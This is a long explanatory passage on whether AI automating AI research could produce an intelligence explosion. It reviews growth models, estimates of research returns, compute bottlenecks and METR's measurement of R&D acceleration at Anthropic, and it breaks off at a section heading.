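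The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose AI systems that do research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which would be a singularity. This only happens if the cycles shrink fast enough. If they took two years, one year, eight months and six months, with the *n*th cycle taking 2/*n* years, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity however much each cycle achieved.

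There also cannot be one if the cycles have any minimum length. Some cycles already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around a model. Better methods for a main training run take months, and a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also made progress.

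In the worked example, suppose r is 1.5, β is 1, and each cycle produces one doubling but takes at least three months. The first six doublings then take 37 months instead of 36, and the first twelve take 55 months instead of 40. From the fifth doubling onwards, A grows 16-fold a year, so the minimum cycle time prevents a singularity but still allows extremely fast progress.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that progress could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over research from people, settle at a faster exponential rate once research cycles can get no shorter, and eventually level off. The length of the gap would then depend mainly on when the phase of machine-speed research began and how fast progress was during it.

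The paper also warns against inferring an explosion from a few months of data. If an AI's measured ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. The first three months' figures might still look like the start of a hyperbola.

### Whether cheaper AI is enough

The standard model also measures all research in the same units, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million copies of a weak AI might likewise fail to do what one good researcher can.

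Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result and can only partly substitute for one another. Better technology increases both AI's capability, which Tadepalli defines as the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is the output from each unit of computation on those tasks.

Efficiency alone can raise research capacity only so far, because some tasks require people. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise capacity to only about six times what the human staff could achieve alone, at Tadepalli's central setting for how well tasks can make up for one another. If tasks could not make up for one another at all, the limit would be twice what the staff could achieve alone.

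Greater capability alone also fails, because only greater efficiency can add to the AI workforce while the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and its chips can run AI that does the work of another 1,000. Teaching the AI more tasks lets the company divide the work better, but total capacity never exceeds that of 2,000 researchers.

The model consequently has two conditions for a sustained explosion:

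λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first is the earlier condition on r. In the second, μ (mu) measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A rises, and σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how well one task can make up for another. The weaker of the two determines the long-run outcome. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

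Tadepalli estimates AI capability from the length of the software and research tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that very long tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as their length increases.

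Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though Tadepalli does not treat that as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. So greater efficiency alone is not enough in theory, but on current evidence, slow efficiency gains are more likely to prevent an explosion than a shortage of tasks that AI can learn. The model leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress even if both conditions held.

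### Explosions that stop early and gaps that close without one

Real technology has limits that the growth equation leaves out, so Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a fixed amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r started at 1.5 and software could double 30 times, r would fall to 1 after ten doublings. Progress would accelerate until AI software was about a thousand times better than at the start, then slow down.

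A particular explosion might stop much sooner. Silicon chips and neural networks could reach their limits well below what other technologies would allow, and AI might lack the data to learn some skills. How far an explosion went would then depend on the technology that started it.

An increase in A also need not be an increase in intelligence. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a doubling of software means any improvement as useful as doubling the number of copies. A thousandfold rise could therefore mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, more capable ones, or some mixture. Even unlimited computation might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that nobody can reliably score. The loop could produce a superintelligent AI researcher, in the AI Futures Project's sense, that was still no better than people at some other tasks.

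The gap could also be short without an intelligence explosion. Good's machine at double the price did not depend on AI improving AI. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running many times faster than a person, might together amount to superintelligence, even though none of them was cleverer than a human. This would take a great deal of computation but no self-improvement.

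A constant speed-up could also make the gap short. If AI made research ten times as fast and it got no faster after that, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace. Even with r below 1, the gap could be short if the loop starts fast enough. In the worked example, six doublings at r = 0.7 take 129 months because the first takes a year. If the first took one month, all six would take less than eleven months.

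## Whether harder research and scarce computing power would stop the acceleration

Critics doubt that progress would keep accelerating once AI improves AI, for two main reasons. Good ideas may run out faster than the AI systems that do research multiply, or companies may have too few chips to test them. Either problem would lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence, but researchers have only begun to estimate by how much.

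### Fishing in a pond that nobody restocks

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that sustaining that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research has become less productive in other fields too. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

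Thorstad uses these figures to argue against sustained acceleration. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. AI researchers would be fishing in the same depleted pond. Thorstad grants that AI has one advantage over human scientists, who must spend more and more time learning what others have already discovered. But he argues that even a slight fall in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

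He also thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a past period of acceleration is not enough. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026, but its growth slowed instead.

According to *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026), the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities for the decline in research productivity, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. If institutions are the cause, AI researchers inside a company might avoid much of the problem.

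A more direct reply is that AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. The chip industry took four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. But that growth rate depends partly on heavy spending on new chips. If the stock of chips were fixed and algorithms improved threefold a year, the same increase would take just over two and a half years, and the AI researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms.

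The 18-fold increase in research effort is also weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times at the pace of Moore's law, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of transistor counts. If each doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the returns parameter r would have been about 5, and progress would have accelerated sharply. That didn't happen because better chips don't produce more chip researchers.

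Thorstad is right that falling productivity compounds, but in a loop of self-improving AI the number of researchers compounds too. Tom Davidson, who replied to Thorstad in 2025 with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, has built several growth models that compare these two effects, including the one with Houlden.

### Estimates of r

The data for AI are much poorer than for chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers grew. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1 once AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden, who also allow for the chips that experiments need, use a central value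 of about 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a lower figure by estimating how much AI helps research today. They split the loop into three links:

- **From research to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and the experimental computing power behind it. Each 1% increase in research effort has therefore brought about 1% more efficiency.
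- **From algorithms to ability.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each extra point has taken roughly 15% more effective compute.
- **From ability to research.** For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

There is almost no direct evidence on the last link, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. If AI gave them no help in February 2025, their productivity rose about 9% per point. That implies an r of a little under 0.6, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit.

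In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means an r between 0.1 and 0.2. He presents the loop's strength using Cunningham and colleagues' model, so much of the difference may come from less generous estimates of how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite another survey in which technical workers reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would leave the loop about three and a half to seven times too weak. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology.

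A November 2026 analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Garicano and Imas also fitted a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

| Estimate | Evidence | Implied r |
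|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software progress compared with numbers of human researchers | Probably above 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Similar evidence, with an allowance for experiments | About 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency gains and the length of tasks AI can do | Close to 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reported productivity gains compared with model ability | Below 0.6 so far, and rising |
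| Naam | Current data on the strength of the loop | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Garicano and Imas | Research spending compared with progress | No single figure, but sceptical |

### Why the estimates disagree

The largest disagreement arises partly because the estimates cover different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could replace every researcher, so that doubling efficiency would double the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation covers a period when people still did much of the work and AI sped up only parts of it. A feedback loop can be weak at that stage and become strong later. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains in AI ability to speed up research more over time, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An r of 0.6 today is therefore weak evidence about r after AGI.

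The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year while a company doubles its staff and triples its experimental computing power. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency has grown about 1.6 times as fast as staff, but at the same rate as computing power. A study that leaves out computing power can therefore credit researchers with progress that came from more experiments.

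Even the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a finished model. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply a return on research of about 0.4 to 2.1. Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur to the rate of algorithmic progress.

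The resources needed per unit of progress are harder to interpret because they depend on the unit. On the Epoch index, each additional point takes about the same *percentage* increase in effective compute, so the absolute increase is larger each time. A scale like that almost guarantees that each point will take more resources than the last. This would count against an explosion only if the resources needed per point rose faster than better AI reduced the resources needed for research, a comparison that r again measures.

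The answer can also differ between one company and the whole industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, which gives a ratio much like r. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined ratio is 1.1, so the industry would be in a self-amplifying loop even though neither company would be on its own. An estimate from one company's internal data would not show this.

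A single value of r can't determine the length of the gap either, because research may keep getting harder. In Burtsev's main example, ability (x) runs from 0 to 1, with AGI at an illustrative 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x), which is 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. If the strength of the feedback stays at 5, the loop amplifies itself until ability reaches 0.6, a third of the way from AGI to superintelligence. Progress would then continue without the self-amplification. A new kind of AI with more room for improvement could restart it.

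### Falling gains on a saturated benchmark

People often cite slowing benchmark scores as evidence of diminishing returns. But a test with a maximum score produces smaller and smaller gains near the top even if ability rises steadily. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly grow by the same factor, about 2.7, every year:

| Year | Score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | – |
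| 2 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 95% | 7 points |
| 7 | 98% | 3 points |

The underlying improvement is the same every year, but the last gain is less than a seventh of the largest. The model's error rate still falls by more than half in the final year. In the early years the gains grow, which wrongly suggests that the underlying improvement is accelerating.

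A better method is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, researchers can use their results to put the two tests on a common scale, and then compare models that have taken only one of them. Genewein and colleagues recommend this method, called benchmark stitching, for extrapolating progress, and the Epoch index uses it. The combined scale isn't limited by the ceiling of any single test, but claims about acceleration still depend on the scale.

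### Experiments that need chips

Even an endless supply of good ideas might not sustain the acceleration, because AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. Thorstad makes a related point about algorithms. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the program gets only ten times faster.

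How much this limits research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Better researchers might choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller models or learn more from each result. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of chips to researchers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. This is not the σ in Tadepalli's model. If σ is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

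A standard formula for research output, with equal weights on computing power K and labour L, is:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. It then adds AI researchers without adding any chips for experiments. Its research output rises as follows:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
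| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 320,000 |

If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed twice its starting level, however many researchers the company adds. If σ is 0.8, the limit is 16 times the starting level. A compute bottleneck can therefore rule out endless acceleration but still let research become several times faster, which might shorten the gap a great deal.

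### One set of data with two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and the computing power behind published models between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

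The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 26% more computing power per employee, σ is about 2.6. The simplest version of the analysis estimated σ at 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of research computing power with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the leading models. They did this because some ideas show their value only near full size, so a given amount of computing power allows fewer realistic experiments as the leading models get larger. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements, so more AI researchers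 would add nothing without more experiments.

The two answers differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive as the leading models grew. Companies bought far more computation per employee as its price fell, which is what we would expect if it could replace labour. But they also devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power while experiments became more expensive, which is what we would expect if they could not do without those experiments.

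Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power in most years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing power. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant in their data, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing power in another way.

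With a fixed number of chips, the prospects for an explosion depend heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether AI researchers multiply fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If σ is below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping, and acceleration can continue only if research gets *easier* as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant human workforce could then have set off an explosion without AI.

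AI could ease the bottleneck by getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size were as informative as a full-size test, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Past data come almost entirely from human researchers, so they can't be used to determine how good AI will become at this.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

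Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people would cost less. A company could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both.

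Doubling may be too small a change to settle the question. In the formula above, doubling only the researchers raises output by about 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers can hardly guess their team's output precisely enough to tell the two apart. With 100 times the researchers, output is 2 times the starting level if σ is 0.5 and 35 times if it is 2.58, so an experiment with a very large amount of AI labour would be far more informative.

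Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They also want to know how much computing power goes into experiments, how quickly algorithms are improving inside the companies, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help estimate σ and r.

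Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Better algorithms may need bigger computers

Scarce chips could also limit the value of successful research, because some new algorithms help large models more than small ones. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, methods for initial training recently improved by an estimated 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some improvements may therefore be of little use until a company has enough chips to train a larger model.

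Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing. AI researchers could therefore improve algorithms enormously without increasing the ability of the best model. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but estimates of r that treat every past improvement as independent of scale will be too high.

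### Making more chips

The supply of chips can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Better AI can also help pay for this growth, design better chips and eventually run the chip factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes these slower feedback loops from the one in which AI improves AI software.

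Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if none could alone. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6, loops through revenue, chips and data would have to contribute another 0.4 for growth to become explosive. If they did, the weakness of the software loop would affect how quickly acceleration came more than whether it came.

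But the hardware loops are slow, because companies have to get permission for factories and data centres, build them and find electricity for them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. If acceleration had to wait for new chip factories, the gap would more likely be several years than several months.

### Work that nobody can reliably check

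More chips would not help much if AI researchers could not tell which of their ideas were good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research offers the same reliable feedback as mathematics problems and programming contests. An experiment shows whether a new method trains a model faster, so AI can practise on thousands of examples and may soon do this research better than the best people.

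This is most convincing for narrow improvements. A program that runs twice as fast and gives the same output is plainly better. It is much harder to tell whether a new design will eventually produce better scientific judgement, or whether a long research plan written by a superhuman AI is brilliant or subtly wrong. Human experts may be unable to evaluate such work, and another AI may make the same mistake as the first. If the company trains its next model on a wrong evaluation, the error can carry over into later models.

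AI might therefore speed up some parts of research and leave others almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level software that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency. AI could easily measure its progress on that task, but could at most double the efficiency. Gains of this kind would produce a spurt of progress that ended when the only problems left were ones AI could not yet solve.

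Adding more AI agents to the research may not help with those problems. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects large groups of agents to waste more of their effort and repeat one another's work. Human researchers already crowd around successful ideas. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an analysis of computer science since 1990 which suggests that major AI breakthroughs draw so much attention that the variety of ideas shrinks. A million copies of one model could crowd together even more, unless their developers found a way to make them disagree productively.

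## What has been measured inside AI companies

The estimates of r disagree partly because outsiders know little about how much AI helps the companies that build it. In late 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside group, study its internal data. After eleven weeks, they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best direct evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up AI research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

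METR's figure is a rate of AI progress. People often confuse it with the productivity of a company's staff, which can rise much faster. They also confuse it with the strength of the self-improvement loop, which determines whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to go public, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The team did not try out the unreleased models.

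The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

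Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team, but not all, thought a doubling was likely, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. AI could have improved more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing, and the index would not show it.

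### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on an explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Readers can't check how METR weighed such accounts, because Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that this information could help other developers go faster, which is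 plausible, but without it readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training computation goes into the finished model, while research computation goes into the experiments that show how to build it. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

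software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If labour and computation grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half when counting the extra chips separately.

The dispute is partly about words, since a company that buys chips because AI has made them more useful is still responding to AI. But it matters for estimating the length of the gap, because if every increase in speed needs more chips, progress can accelerate only as fast as the company can get them.

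### What the public data show

The Epoch index itself is public. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high and above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point corresponds to 15% more effective compute. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to a sevenfold annual gain in effective compute. Doubling the pace to 28 points would correspond to a fiftyfold annual gain, because the increases compound.

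Ramez Naam considers the self-improvement loop far too weak to sustain itself, and before METR's report came out he read the public data as showing no acceleration. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace.

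A company could produce a jump of that kind without faster research, by spending unusually heavily on one very large model. Suppose its score normally rises 14 points a year, and the large model adds an extra 10. The score rises 24 points that year, but if it rises 14 the next year, the underlying pace never changed.

METR could help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change because it had scores for models that Anthropic had used internally but never released. It dated each model by the day most employees got access. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Naam's reading is now hard to maintain for Anthropic. It is more defensible for the industry as a whole, where the estimate is 1.4 and the analysis includes few or no unreleased models from other companies.

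However, progress can speed up without AI improving itself. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the pace of progress on the Epoch index had already roughly doubled in early 2024, when AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. METR's comparison period begins at about that time, so the recent doubling is in addition to an earlier one that AI systems doing research cannot have caused.

An industry's total can also grow at a faster rate when no single company's growth has sped up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue, which helps pay for chips. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined rate rose because Anthropic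 became a larger part of the total.

### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

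In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing is evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect and adds no new measurement to METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

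The estimated speed-up had been close to twofold for months. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to establish in which month progress reached twice the old rate.

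### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa (2026), in a research note for METR with which some colleagues disagree, worked out what the figure could mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is

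Y = C^0.5 × N^0.5

where C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Research also needs chips. In Greenblatt's formula, with no extra computation, 2.8 times the labour makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

Adjusting for longer code lowers the result further. In an earlier METR trial, developers seem to have written about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI as without it, though this estimate is very rough. The right-hand column applies that figure to Anthropic.

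| | Code as concise as before | Code 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged | 8× | 8× |
| Useful code | 8× | 4.4× |
| Output per researcher | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Speed of research | 1.8× | 1.5× |

The assumption that code can partly substitute for other work matters little. Kwa finds that output per researcher rises to about 2.75 to 2.9 times its earlier level under a wide range of assumptions, as long as a line of code is as useful as it used to be. If each hour of thinking required a fixed amount of code, even code that took no time to write would only let researchers spend all their time thinking, which would double both thinking and code. Code output rose eightfold, so either code can partly substitute for thinking or much of the new code contributes little.

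The estimate may be too high, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code on which an experiment's validity depends. Adjusting for this lowers it to between 2.3 and 2.7. Researchers also use AI to write things they would once have skipped, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the work was worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

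Kwa estimates the gain from coding help alone at a factor of roughly 2.5. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace, since by Greenblatt's formula a doubling would take about 3.5 times the labour.

### Where the help stops

Anthropic also tests research skills more directly, by giving each new model code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

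Two human researchers spent a week on the open problem of whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

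Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI would therefore be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who had chosen badly, but a company that let it make every such decision would often replace a good choice with a worse one.

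As code became easier to produce, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. Automated review can help, but Anthropic found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Asking staff and timing them

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic had cited a different staff survey in its February risk report. In May, METR (2026) judged that this earlier survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

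People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect today, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to discount later polls that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Some of the developers who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

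METR (2026) also asked technical workers about speed and value separately. Someone who finishes ten tasks in the time one used to take is working much faster, but may have added little value if nine of the tasks were not worth doing.

A newer study design gives every participant AI and varies the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model to a later one, on a single task with an obvious measure of success, so it can't be compared with polls about working without any AI.

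Much less is known about other companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of about 1.6 shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

### Why staff speed up more than progress does

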